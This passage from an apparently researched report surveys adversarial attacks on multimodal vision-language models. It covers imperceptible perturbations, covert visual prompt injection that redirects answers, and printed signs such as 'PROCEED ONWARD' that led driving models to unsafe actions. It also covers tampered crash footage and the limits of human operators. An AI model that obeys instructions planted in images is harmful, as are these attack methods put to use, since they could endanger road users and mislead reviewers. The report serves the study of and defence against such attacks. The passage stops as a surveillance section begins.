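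At 2/255, in 52 percent of trials people chose the version that the perturbation predicted, against 50 percent for guessing. A neural network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations chose that version 85.3 percent of the time. Averaged over all four budgets, the effect on people was between 5 and 7 percentage points. The effect is real but tiny, and it appeared only because the researchers made people choose when the obvious content of the picture favored neither option. When people classified single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

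Zhou and Firestone (2019) had earlier made a stronger claim in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They reported that people could anticipate the labels machines gave to strange images, including ones that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that people were making educated guesses from colours and other superficial features, and that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for this. The experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues avoid much of that objection, because both pictures in a pair share their obvious features.

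People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to fine patterns in images, but they weight those patterns very differently. People judged perturbations from self-attention networks to look more like the intended object than perturbations from older convolutional networks. The self-attention perturbations also followed the edges of things in the picture more closely. This bears on multimodal models because most current vision encoders use self-attention. Even so, nothing in these experiments suggests that a person who looks at an altered omelette will report a cat, so having a person look at the footage remains a sound check on the model.

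### What an operator notices

That check works only if someone looks at the right thing. A person may be unable to see a change even when searching for it, as seems to happen with faces at 4/255. They may be able to see it but be paying attention to something else. Or they may notice it and blame it on a cheap camera. The last case is common enough that *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) gave it a separate grade, "perceptible difference but not annoying", and found that such changes were enough to fool the networks it tested.

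An operator watching live cameras is limited most by attention. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, asked 171 people to watch security footage of an alley and describe anything suspicious aloud. About half were infantry personnel who regularly monitored such cameras. During a staged quarrel, drug deal and bicycle theft, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. She either left a suspicious parcel or wore a pirate costume with a parrot on her shoulder.

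Afterwards, 66 percent of participants failed to report her correctly. Among those who had been shown the parcel, 55 percent failed. Yet all 20 people in a pilot test had spotted her when told to look. Experience made no significant difference. Some participants had noticed somebody but got the details wrong, and one remembered a man with a saxophone. Even if those answers count as detections, 39 percent missed her.

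If people can overlook a pirate in the middle of the picture, an attacker has little need to keep a perturbation below 4/255. Each participant also had one good screen, while a control room may have dozens of worse ones. The study didn't test several screens at once, but dividing attention among them would probably make people miss more.

People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Näsholm and colleagues cite a simulated baggage-screening experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30 percent when only one bag in a hundred did. Manipulated footage would presumably be even rarer.

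Fatigue may matter less than people often assume. Laboratory studies since 1948 have found that people detect fewer targets the longer they watch. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a drop of 15 percent over half an hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, explain that watchers may become less able to tell targets from everything else, which lowers d′, or may start to require more evidence before they respond, which need not lower it. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four studies of the decline in real work, and the two on radar operators had conflicting results. Näsholm and colleagues found no significant difference between people who watched for two minutes and those who watched for 43.

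Someone who reviews a recording because they already suspect it can freeze a frame, enlarge it and brighten the shadows. The attacker then loses most of the protection that distraction gave, and the limits of eyesight matter more. A perturbation at 16/255 on a plain wall may be obvious, while one at 4/255 could still go unnoticed. But the reviewer only has to see that the scene doesn't match the model's description, even if they can't find the perturbation.

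## How these failures differ from those of image classifiers

Researchers have attacked and defended image classifiers for over a decade, and some of what they learned also applies to multimodal models. But a model that answers in sentences can make kinds of errors that a classifier cannot, and the question it is asked sometimes prevents an error that a classifier would make.

### Weaknesses they share

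A file that holds two pictures can fool any system that decodes it differently from the viewer's software, whatever kind of network the system uses. *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024) reports that a transparency trick worked on sixteen systems, including the classifiers MobileNetV2 and Inception, the detector YOLOv5, and GPT-4 Vision. In one test, a person would have seen a rising stock chart, while GPT-4 Vision described a falling one stored in the same file. α-Cloak also fooled five detectors and Gemini.

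A detector returns boxes, and if the software draws them over the footage, the operator sees at once that a box around an empty stretch of road looks wrong. For the hidden cycling scene from Yi and colleagues, Gemini instead returned a paragraph, which included the detail that a person became visible on the left-hand pavement after the cyclist had left the frame. Nobody could tell from reading this that the visible video showed something else.

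Perturbations carry over from image classifiers to multimodal models because both process images with the same kind of network. Jain and colleagues point out that developers often train the vision encoder on images before connecting it to a language model, so the encoder keeps its existing weaknesses. An image altered to fool a classifier can then fool the encoder too, which gives the language model false information about the image.

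Few experiments have tested a classifier and a multimodal model on the same altered pictures. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) made the closest comparison in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*. They altered everyday photographs within a perturbation limit of 8/255, using only the vision encoder to compute the changes. They used each encoder as a classifier by checking which label's text best matched the picture. They also asked multimodal models built on the same encoders to name the main object, and matched each answer to the same list of labels.

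| Encoder used as a classifier | Accuracy before and after | Multimodal model built on it | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89%, 31% | LLaVA-1.5 | 88%, 48% |
| EVA-CLIP | 94%, 19% | BLIP-2 | 86%, 29% |
| EVA-CLIP | 94%, 19% | InstructBLIP | 90%, 21% |

All three multimodal models lost much of their accuracy, although the attack did not target their language models. LLaVA was less affected than CLIP, but the researchers had designed the perturbation to disrupt how CLIP matches pictures with labels, a method LLaVA doesn't use. CLIP classifies from one summary of the whole picture, while LLaVA receives a token for each region. An attack on those tokens would probably have reduced LLaVA's accuracy more, so the difference doesn't show that a language model makes vision more robust. In a harder test that required matching each picture to its caption, CLIP fell from 58 to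 10 percent and LLaVA's descriptions from 37 to 13 percent.

CLIP is also an unusual classifier because it can match a picture to any text a user supplies. Comparing a multimodal model with a conventional network trained on a fixed list of labels might give different results, but neither this experiment nor the two other comparisons below tested such a network.

### Answers outside any list

NVIDIA's traffic-light demonstration from January 2026 shows how little an attacker has to change to get an answer outside any predefined list. PaliGemma 2, an open multimodal model from Google, was given a picture of a red light and the fixed question "should I stop or go?" The model's output for the original picture was "stop".

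Before each word of an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and in this set-up it outputs the token with the highest one. NVIDIA had full access to the model and searched for pixel changes that would lower

L = −(z_go − z_stop),

where z_go and z_stop are the logits of the two words. After four rounds "stop" was still ahead, by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight rounds "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty by 13.7 to 5.6. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so by the end the model rated "go" about 3,400 times as likely as "stop".

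Up to this point, the attack is the same as one on a two-label classifier. NVIDIA then ran it again with "eject" as the target word and no other change to the method, and the model answered "eject". PaliGemma's vocabulary has roughly 250,000 tokens, and longer answers can combine them in any order.

A developer can restore a fixed list of answers by accepting only "stop" or "go". That check would catch "eject" but still accept "go", the answer that would send a car across a junction. NVIDIA more broadly advises developers to ask how the rest of the system would cope with unplanned output. The company also tried confining the changes to a white square, as a stand-in for a sticker, but found the result so sensitive to placement, lighting and camera noise that a real sticker would be unlikely to work.

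Free text can also make an error more believable to the person reading it. In an example from Zini and colleagues, a small open model described an altered picture of a military tank as an ambulance. A classifier could make the same mistake, but it would return only a wrong label and a score, while a multimodal model can also generate an explanation. If a guard asked whether to let the vehicle through, the model might well answer yes and mention the emergency, because its explanation would be based on the same false visual tokens as its first answer. In semantic fusion, real details from the scene make such an explanation even more believable.

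A classifier's label comes with a confidence score, so an operator can send low-scoring pictures to a person. The score offers little protection against an attack, as Amazon's confident identification of the wrong president showed. A multimodal model's prose usually comes without a score.

### Words in the picture

CLIP and the models built on it can recognise written words in images, so those words can also mislead them. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCAM* with 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside the object. For comparison, they used copies of the photographs with the writing covered in the note's colour. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

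| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, used as a classifier | 99% | 34% |
| LLaVA with an 8-billion-parameter language model | 98% | 40% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion | 98% | 58% |
| LLaVA, 13 billion | 99% | 58% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion | 99% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% |

CLIP scored 34 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it followed the note more often than the object. All four LLaVA models use this version of CLIP as their encoder, yet their scores range from 40 to 85 percent. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that multimodal models inherit the encoder's weakness and that a larger language model can offset it. Size doesn't fully explain the scores, since the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored only 71 percent. And because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their encoders, we can't tell whether the good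 results for GPT-4o and Claude come from better encoders or bigger language models.

Multimodal models therefore did better than the classifier when the words were plainly visible. The notes were also easy to spot, and a person would know to ignore them. Text that suits its surroundings is harder to dismiss. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an earlier attack, SceneTAP, which uses a language model to plan wording and placement so that the text looks natural to people. SceneTAP misled leading multimodal models even when researchers put the text into real scenes.

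A multimodal model seems to pick up an encoder's weaknesses more readily than its strengths. Westerhoff and colleagues saw no clear gain when they gave LLaVA an encoder that had resisted the notes better on its own, and the model's overall performance dropped. For perturbations, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports more success from training the whole model around a robust encoder. Under strong attacks, this raised caption scores by an average of 28 points over models that had such an encoder plugged in without that training. The scores use the CIDEr scale, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people.

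Words can also give instructions to a multimodal model, but not to a classifier. Jain and colleagues argue that the ability to follow instructions makes these models both useful and vulnerable, and 14 of the 65 works they tabulate are mainly about attacks on this ability. Most such attacks use text that anyone can see.

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, made the text nearly invisible, keeping all changes to the picture within 16/255. In one test, the model had to describe a picture, and the researchers tried to replace the description with a sentence such as a recommendation to search for a particular website. In the other, the model had to answer science questions, and they tried to make it answer "None of the above" to every question. They had no access to the internals of any of the four models.

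| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 74% | 53% | 81% | 7% |
| Answering a question | 82% | 58% | 79% | 2% |

Each figure comes from 100 pictures and uses M-Attack's similarity threshold of 0.3, applied here to the sentence the attacker wanted. For descriptions, the average similarity on GPT-4o was only 0.34, so many of the successes were partial. For questions it was 0.82, the same as the success rate, so when the attack worked, the model gave almost exactly the answer the attacker wanted. In a repeat of the description test with 1,000 pictures, the attack succeeded 65 percent of the time on GPT-4o, 54 percent on GPT-5 and 73 percent on Gemini 2.5.

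Ding and colleagues call the changes difficult to notice but report no test with viewers, and people can sometimes see changes of up to 16/255. Claude's resistance may not last, because a better-aimed attack greatly raised the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study's attack allows a wider choice of falsehoods than the attacks on scenes, because a hidden sentence can prompt an answer that no photograph could show.

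### When the question helps

A perturbation harms a model's answers to some questions more than others. *CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with four questions about one altered video. The model called a Mercedes-Benz a Fiat, an ordinary recognition error. On two other questions, it recognised what was in the picture but gave an answer that was wrong in the context. It correctly answered the last question, about non-Newtonian fluids (liquids whose thickness changes under force), apparently from what it had learned in training.

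A classifier does nothing after recognition, so it cannot fail in the second way or recover in the third. One video can't show how common each outcome is, but the researchers also tested the attack on a large set of video questions, with a language model scoring each answer from 0 to 3. They computed the attack on a small open model, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. It lowered the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 1.59 to 1.39 and that of GPT-4.1 mini from 1.88 to 1.70. Gemini's average fell by 0.26 points on perception questions and by 0.09 on reasoning questions. These drops are modest, and both models scored well below 3 even on the unaltered videos.

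Cui and colleagues had found a similar pattern in still pictures. The same perturbations cut LLaVA's accuracy from 88 to 48 percent at naming the main object, but only from 78 to 64 percent on a broad set of questions about everyday photographs. On illustrated science questions, its accuracy fell only from 72 to 69 percent, even though attacks on the encoder were just as effective.

The researchers' explanation is that an attack on the main object leaves the rest of the picture largely readable. In one attacked photograph, LLaVA could no longer recognise a plane and got its colour wrong, but it could still tell whether the photograph was taken at sunset. Accuracy fell most on questions that began with "what" and least on those that began with "is", "has" or "can". Guessing could account for part of this difference, because a model that can't see the picture would still get about half of all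 yes-or-no questions right. Other questions can be answered from their wording alone. For example, when asked why a cow was lying down, LLaVA said it was resting. Many of the science questions can also be answered without the picture, so the three-point drop is a poor measure of how well LLaVA could see the attacked images.

The researchers then added a sentence describing the correct object to the question, and accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from 48 to 74 percent for LLaVA and from 29 to 88 percent for BLIP-2. But the added sentence practically contained the answer. Under a much heavier attack, with visible noise, BLIP-2's encoder alone classified 0.01 percent of the pictures correctly, while BLIP-2 with the added sentence got 98 percent right, slightly more than on clean pictures. Cui and colleagues suspect that it had stopped using the picture and was repeating the text. Such text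 helps only if it is true. If an operator told a model that a camera normally shows an empty road, the model might report an empty road even when something was on it.

Nobody knows the correct object in advance, so the researchers also tested a version that works without knowing it. They asked LLaVA about 20 candidate objects one at a time, each with its own description, and chose the one for which the model's confidence was highest. Accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 48 to 65 percent, partly because the task was easier, as the right object was always among the 20. On a different collection, ImageNet, the same procedure raised accuracy on clean pictures from 28 to 91 percent.

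A later test shows that the content of the added text may matter little. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) used the CIDEr score to measure LLaVA's captions for pictures altered at 8/255, with several prompts.

| Text added to the request for a caption | Clean pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 119 | 23 |
| A note that the image could be adversarially perturbed | 113 | 102 |
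| An instruction to consider the image perturbed | 64 | 60 |
| A string of random characters | 121 | 105 |

The warning seems to have worked very well, but random characters did slightly better (last row), so the model can't have needed to understand that somebody had tampered with the picture. Most likely the perturbation had been fitted to the original request, and any change at the start of the prompt was enough to stop it working.

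*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) describes software that defends a model by rephrasing the question, splitting it into smaller ones and combining the answers according to how well they agree. The paper reports consistent gains against several kinds of perturbation in question answering, classification and captioning, without retraining the model. The method would probably help less against attacks such as VISTA and token alignment, which hardly depend on how the question is worded.

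Hidden instructions largely remove the protection that context provides. Ding and colleagues drew their science questions from ScienceQA, the collection on which LLaVA had lost three points in Cui and colleagues' study. The written questions were just as informative as before, yet GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 82 percent of the time. The two studies used different models and budgets, but they also used different kinds of attack. Cui and colleagues removed visual evidence, which the text of the question could make up for, whereas a hidden instruction gives the model a directive that conflicts with the question.

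### Why a classifier's error rate does not carry over

For a given set of pictures and one list of labels, a classifier has a single error rate. A multimodal model has one for every kind of question, and its overall rate is

E = Σ w_q · e_q,

where e_q is the error rate on questions of kind q and w_q is the share of such questions. On attacked photographs, LLaVA was wrong about the main object 52 percent of the time and lost 36 percent of the available credit on the broader questions. If a quarter of an operator's questions were of the first kind and the rest of the second, the combined figure would be 40 percent. CLIP's error rate of 69 percent on the same kind of attack predicts none of these numbers.

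An attack's effect can vary widely between tasks, even within one model. In CAVALRY-V's tests on still pictures, the attack lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for recognising celebrities from 160 to 102 out of 200, but its score for detecting whether an object was present fell only from 200 to 195. Its score for judging positions rose from 113 to 135, which is presumably chance and a reason not to read much into any one category.

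Using the same formula for both kinds of system doesn't make the results comparable. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed one fixed perturbation at 12/255 and added it to every picture. They defined success as the share of the original score that a system lost,

(s_clean − s_altered) / s_clean.

The scores of nine CLIP-type encoders, used as classifiers, fell by 76 percent on average. Those of four multimodal models fell by between 4 and 67 percent, depending on the model and the test. The classifiers were scored on accuracy, so labelling a picture of a dog "cat" earns no credit. Captions were scored with CIDEr, which still gives credit for the beach if a dog on a beach is described as "a cat running on a beach". A monitoring system might need only the word that was wrong. Rephrasing can also lower a caption's score even when nothing in it is false.

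A classifier's error rate also leaves out errors that only a multimodal model can make, such as inventing a detail in an otherwise correct report or drawing a wrong conclusion from a correctly recognised scene. To get a comparable figure for a multimodal model, an operator would have to ask one fixed question with a limited set of answers, such as whether anyone is on the fence, and count misses and false alarms on footage that people have already labelled. The operator would have to measure again after changing the question or asking the model to describe the scene instead.

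## Driving

A false description of a road scene endangers people on the road only if it affects the steering or the brakes. Multimodal models are used for several tasks in and around vehicles, and not all of them involve controlling the car.

### What the models do

A multimodal model controls a car most directly when it plans the car's path. In October 2024, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, presented EMMA, a research model based on Gemini that turns sensor data directly into a path for the car (Waymo, 2024). Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* shows EMMA taking in camera images, the car's recent movements and a command such as "turn left", and returning the points the car should pass through next. If such a model misreads an image, it can steer the car to the wrong place.

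Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a later design with three networks. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) for quick reactions. The second, the Driving VLM, interprets rare or complicated scenes from camera pictures. Waymo trained this vision-language model (the industry's usual name for a multimodal model) using Gemini and adapted it to driving. Both networks feed a third, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The Driving VLM can therefore influence where the car goes, but so can the first network, which also uses radar and lidar. Waymo (2026) still described this design in August 2026.

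Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, defended the company's approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He said that even the best models hallucinate and that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk. Waymo competes with companies that build such systems, so he isn't neutral.

Other models also explain what they are doing. NVIDIA's Alpamayo produces a line of reasoning and a path at the same time. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of Alpamayo instructions with misspellings, scrambled words and odd capitals, but left the camera images unchanged. The reasoning often changed while the path stayed much the same, and sometimes the path changed a lot while the reasoning hardly did. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the car will drive sensibly, and a wrong one doesn't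 prove that it will crash.

Some models only label recordings. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) used Gemini 2.5 to caption driving videos. A wrong caption does not affect how a car drives unless a developer later trains a planner on it.

A model can also check another system's work. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone system in which a detector proposes several cars and a multimodal model picks the one the police are looking for. A model that checked a car's driving system in this way could cause a dangerous manoeuvre only if the software let it choose or veto an action.

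### Four attacks on driving models

Researchers test driving models in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model answers questions about pictures, and its answers have no effect on what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, its output moves a real or simulated car, so the next picture depends on where the car has gone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, used both. They wanted errors that would carry through from perception to action, so they worked backwards. GPT-4o received a road picture and a wrong action, and wrote down what a driver would have to expect, and then what the driver would have to see, for that action to make sense. The researchers then computed a perturbation on CLIP that minimised

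L = 0.75 · L₁ + 0.05 · L₂ + 0.75 · L₃.

L₁ falls as the image's encoding gets closer to the false story, L₂ falls as CLIP's classification of the scene as safe or unsafe flips, and L₃ falls as the encoding moves away from that of the original image. The attack needed no access to the target model.

In open-loop tests, the score of Dolphins, an open driving model, fell from 45 to 35 out of 100, and GPT-4o's fell from 48 to 34. DriveLM, another driving model, fell from 54 to 46, but its accuracy on questions with a definite answer stayed at 70 percent. Its score fell mostly because of other measures, such as how well its wording matched a reference answer.

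The closed-loop test used LMDrive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The researchers attacked the camera images once every 50 frames. LMDrive's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, fell from 49 to 40. In one run, the car left a straight road and hit a fence. LMDrive performed poorly even without an attack, completing only 59 percent of its routes.

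Wang and colleagues let the perturbation change each pixel value by up to a tenth of the full range, or about 25 steps out of 255. They call it imperceptible, but viewers can sometimes detect a change of 16 steps. A person would probably see the perturbation on a clear sky and might blame the camera.

For a physical test, the same researchers printed conspicuous patches, with no limit on the pixel changes, and put them on a model stop sign and an obstacle car. Two kinds of small robot car then drove around a test track. Dolphins chose the actions, and a language model converted them into wheel speeds. The cars completed 13 of 18 runs without patches and 2 of 18 with them. The researchers did not test an ordinary printed picture of the same size, so some of the failures may have occurred simply because a patch covered part of the sign.

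Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, covered a whole car in the CARLA simulator with a computed pattern. They had the weights of the driving model Dolphins and used them to find the pattern that most changed the model's visual tokens. Dolphins then gave wrong answers about what to do in 78 percent of cases, about what would happen next in 56 percent, and about what was in the scene in 28 percent. A random pattern produced no errors by this measure, so the computed pattern must have done more than make the car look strange.

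The pattern is conspicuous, although somebody might mistake it for an advertising wrap. The camera looked down at the car at 22.5, 45 or 67.5 degrees, and the attack was weakest at 22.5. Even that angle puts a camera five metres away 1.9 metres above the point it is aimed at. The steeper views are more like those from a traffic camera or a drone than those from a car behind. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the attack still works mainly when the attacker has the model's weights.

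An attacker on a real street wouldn't usually know which model a passing car uses. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) therefore computed patches on one driving model and tested them on others (*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*). The models were Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. Computing each patch took about 6,000 queries but didn't require gradients. They designed the patches to be printable but placed them only in the CARLA simulator, on a bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard.

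At the crossing, each patch made its own model recommend the unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 72 to 84 percent of frames. On the other two models the figure was 58 to 72 percent. The researchers express transfer as

T = (success on the other model) / (success on the model used to compute the patch),

and report values from 0.73 to 0.91 at the crossing. One of their entries is too low. The patch from LeapVAD succeeded 71.7 percent of the time on LeapVAD and 72.1 percent on OmniDrive, so the formula gives 1.01, while the paper prints 0.85. Using a different model from everyone else's would evidently protect a car only a little.

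These patches are visible, but a passer-by might mistake one on an advertising panel for abstract art or a broken screen. The study doesn't test this with people.

Bin Jahlan and colleagues attacked recorded driving video in two stages. They first altered only the objects that a detector had found, by up to 32 steps, and then made further changes of up to 16 steps where objects had moved between frames. The second stage made the encodings of neighbouring frames less similar, to disrupt the model's account of the order of events. They computed the changes on models other than the ones they attacked and tested them on 800 clips. Adding the second stage raised the success rate from 33 to 71 percent on Video-LLaVA and from 45 to 84 percent on Qwen2.5-VL, but the rate stayed at about 46 percent on Dolphins.

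An attack counts as a success if the descriptions before and after it share fewer than half of their distinct words. A harmless rewording of "The car stops at a red light" as "a vehicle halts at the red signal" would therefore count, because the two share only four of ten words. Adding "not" to "the pedestrian is crossing in front of the car" would count as a failure, even though it dangerously reverses the meaning, because eight of nine words are shared. Dolphins may have scored better partly because it uses the same stock phrases in every description. The researchers call their changes imperceptible because the altered images score 0.82 on a similarity index where 1 means identical. With changes this large, a careful viewer would probably notice noise around the cars and take it for poor compression.

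| Attack | Access | Test | Result | What a person would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, perturbation | transfer | simulated driving | driving score from 49 to 40 | visible, could pass for camera noise |
| Wang and colleagues, patches | transfer | small robot cars | completed runs from 13 to 2 of 18 | conspicuous |
| Kong and colleagues | white-box | simulated pictures | wrong plan in 78% | conspicuous |
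| Fernandez and colleagues | queries, then transfer | simulated recordings | unsafe advice in 58–72% of frames at the crossing | visible, could pass for an advert |
| Bin Jahlan and colleagues | transfer | real recordings | wording changed in 46–84% of clips | visible, could pass for compression |

Each of the changes is probably visible to people. Their visibility matters less on the road than in a control room, because nobody in a driverless car is comparing the camera picture with the model's description.

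### Signs that give orders

An attacker can mislead a vision-language model with words on a sign instead of a computed pattern. *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write false answers to questions about traffic scenes, then placed the text in the pictures. It tested four open models, LLaVA, Qwen-VL, VILA and Imp. When the text gave one false answer, 39 to 49 percent of the models' counts of cars or people still matched their counts for the clean picture. When it gave false answers to several questions, 1 to 4 percent matched.

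The researchers also added words such as "ANSWER:" to make the text more forceful. This slightly weakened the combined attack on counting, leaving 7 to 14 percent of answers unchanged, but it strengthened the attack on questions about identifying objects. In one case, Qwen-VL recommended a potentially fatal action, then reconsidered as it reasoned about the danger. The physical part of the study consists of a few mock-ups, and Chung and colleagues say the attack would be much less consistent in real traffic.

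Burbano and colleagues optimised a sign's words and colours together. A sign reading "Proceed" failed to make GPT-4o drive on while pedestrians were crossing, but the same word in slightly different colours succeeded. They tested the signs in the DriveLM question-and-answer procedure, using pictures not used in the optimisation. The signs raised the rate at which GPT-4o chose the attacker's action from 2 percent to 82 percent. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 33 percent to 51 percent.

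The researchers then printed signs and photographed them with a small robot car's camera, at different positions and in good and poor light. An obstacle car blocked the way, so the correct answer was to stop. GPT-4o's answer was to go on in 88 percent of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 93 percent with the sign beside it, compared with 4 percent with no sign. In one case, its explanation included the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but its conclusion was still that moving was safe, because the sign read "PROCEED ONWARD".

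Anyone can read these signs, but a human driver is unlikely to obey a sheet of paper on the back of another car. An attacker can make the signs less obvious to bystanders by writing them in another language. Signs in Chinese, Spanish, and a mix of English and Spanish ("Turn izquierda") worked in individual examples.

A driving model can't ignore all text, because many traffic instructions are written. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a model on edited street scenes from six cameras. In one, the model turned right because of the text in an advert. In another, it ignored a "Road Closed" sign and drove on as its user had asked. A filter that removed all text would prevent the first error, but it would also make the model miss every "Road Closed" sign. These are single examples, but they show that the model has to judge who has the authority to give it an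 instruction, which reading the words more accurately wouldn't achieve.

### From a wrong answer to a dangerous manoeuvre

Most of the figures above count the models' answers. Fernandez and colleagues describe their test as closed-loop, but they recorded the simulated drives first and then questioned the models about the frames, so the models' recommendations never affected the car. Burbano and colleagues evaluated their robot car on photographs. Their only closed-loop test used a simulated drone, which chose the unsafe roof in 92 percent of landings when that roof had a sign reading "Safe to land" and never when it had no sign.

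Open-loop results can be a poor guide to closed-loop ones. Among the older attacks that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, AnyAttack lowered Dolphins' open-loop score by 14 percent and LMDrive's closed-loop driving score by only 5 percent, while SGA lowered them by 4 and 13 percent respectively. The models differ, and with three simulator runs per attack, some of the variation may be chance, but an attack's rank in a question-and-answer test is clearly a poor predictor of how many crashes it will cause.

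As a car keeps driving, it can correct an earlier error or make it worse. If it drifts slightly, it takes its next picture from the wrong position, and the error can grow. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues ran Alpamayo in a simulator with one random corruption of the text at each step, up to 72 percent of runs had at least one stretch where the path deviated far enough to be counted, and collisions increased. The runs counted this way were not necessarily dangerous.

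Changes in distance usually make an attack less effective. The camouflage of Kong and colleagues succeeded 78 percent of the time from five metres and 56 percent from ten. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers ten metres in 0.7 seconds, so a pattern that works only at that range would matter mainly in slow traffic. Fernandez and colleagues prepared their patches for brightness changes of only 10 percent, much less than the difference between sun and shade. The pattern in NVIDIA's traffic-light demonstration was also too sensitive to lighting and placement to work as a real sticker.

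*Off the Rails* (2026) shows that digital and physical attacks can have very different results on driving planners that do not use a language model. For one planner, a patch designed for many scenes lowered the driving score by at most 3.3 percent, while direct changes to the camera images did substantial damage. The paper warns against taking the small drop as robustness, because a single patch that has to work in every scene is a weak attack. On another drive, patches caused head-on collisions without sending the car off the road or into the wrong lane.

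How much time the car has to recover depends on what its software does with conflicting answers. Suppose a car at 30 kilometres per hour first sees a pedestrian and a patch from 30 metres, roughly as in the crossing test. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs five metres to stop. That leaves 25 metres, or three seconds, which is enough for six recommendations at half-second intervals. If each has a 70 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all six are wrong is

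0.7⁶ = 0.12.

A planner that brakes on the first warning would fail 12 percent of the time, but it would also brake for every false alarm. A planner that follows the majority and brakes on a tie would fail 74 percent of the time, so smoothing the answers would slightly increase the failure rate. Real errors aren't independent, because the same patch stays in view, so the first planner would probably fail more than 12 percent of the time. Fernandez and colleagues are right that such persistent errors can defeat a filter designed for brief ones.

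Other sensors help with some errors. Lidar and radar can detect a stationary car whatever its paint looks like, and a printed sign doesn't change the distance they measure. But they can't detect whether a traffic light is red or verify that a written instruction is genuine. Wang and colleagues' robot cars carried radar, but one still drove into the obstacle because Dolphins made the decisions and its commands went straight to the controls. The three models Fernandez and colleagues tested use only cameras.

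These success rates can't be assumed to apply to Waymo's cars, because they use a combination of sensors. According to Waymo, its cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, with 82 to 92 percent fewer serious crashes of several kinds than average human drivers over the same distance. That record comes from ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show how the cars would respond to a deliberate attack. None of the four attack studies tested a Waymo car.

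### Tampered files and recorded drives

Yi and colleagues propose a different way to attack a vehicle, using α-Cloak, their transparent video. An attacker would upload the video through a cloud service. The human administrator would see traffic, but the car's perception software would process an empty road, so the car would accelerate or change lanes.

They did not test the attack on a vehicle, and the scenario doesn't fit live driving well. A moving car normally gets its frames from its own cameras, and ordinary camera footage has no alpha (transparency) channel. An attacker who had broken into the connection between the cameras and the driving software could send the software an ordinary false video. Transparency would help only to deceive a person watching the same file, such as a remote operator, and that person would see a dim grey picture instead of the expected colour one. The false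 scene would also have to turn when the car turned and match any lidar or radar data.

The attack is much more plausible on recorded footage. An insurer or fleet manager who asks a model to summarise a crash receives the clip as a file, often from someone with an interest in the outcome. That person can alter the pixels directly, which in a moving car would require breaking into its systems. They don't have to print anything or account for the weather, and they can test several versions on an open model first.

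In one of Bin Jahlan and colleagues' examples, the model Dolphins described a car in the original clip as moving forward and then coming to a stop. After the attack, it described the car only as driving forward. In a dispute about whether a driver stopped at a junction, that omission could determine who is blamed.

Frame sampling can also make a model miss events in recorded footage, even when nobody has tampered with it. At one frame per second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves 14 metres between frames, far enough to enter and leave a pedestrian crossing. A reviewer has time to check a recorded clip, unlike a decision made while the car is moving. But if the model is labelling thousands of clips for training, a person may never look at the one it got wrong.

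## Surveillance video

Security cameras record far more footage than anyone can watch. Companies now sell multimodal models that describe each clip in words, and people often use the description to decide whether to open the clip.

### How the products work

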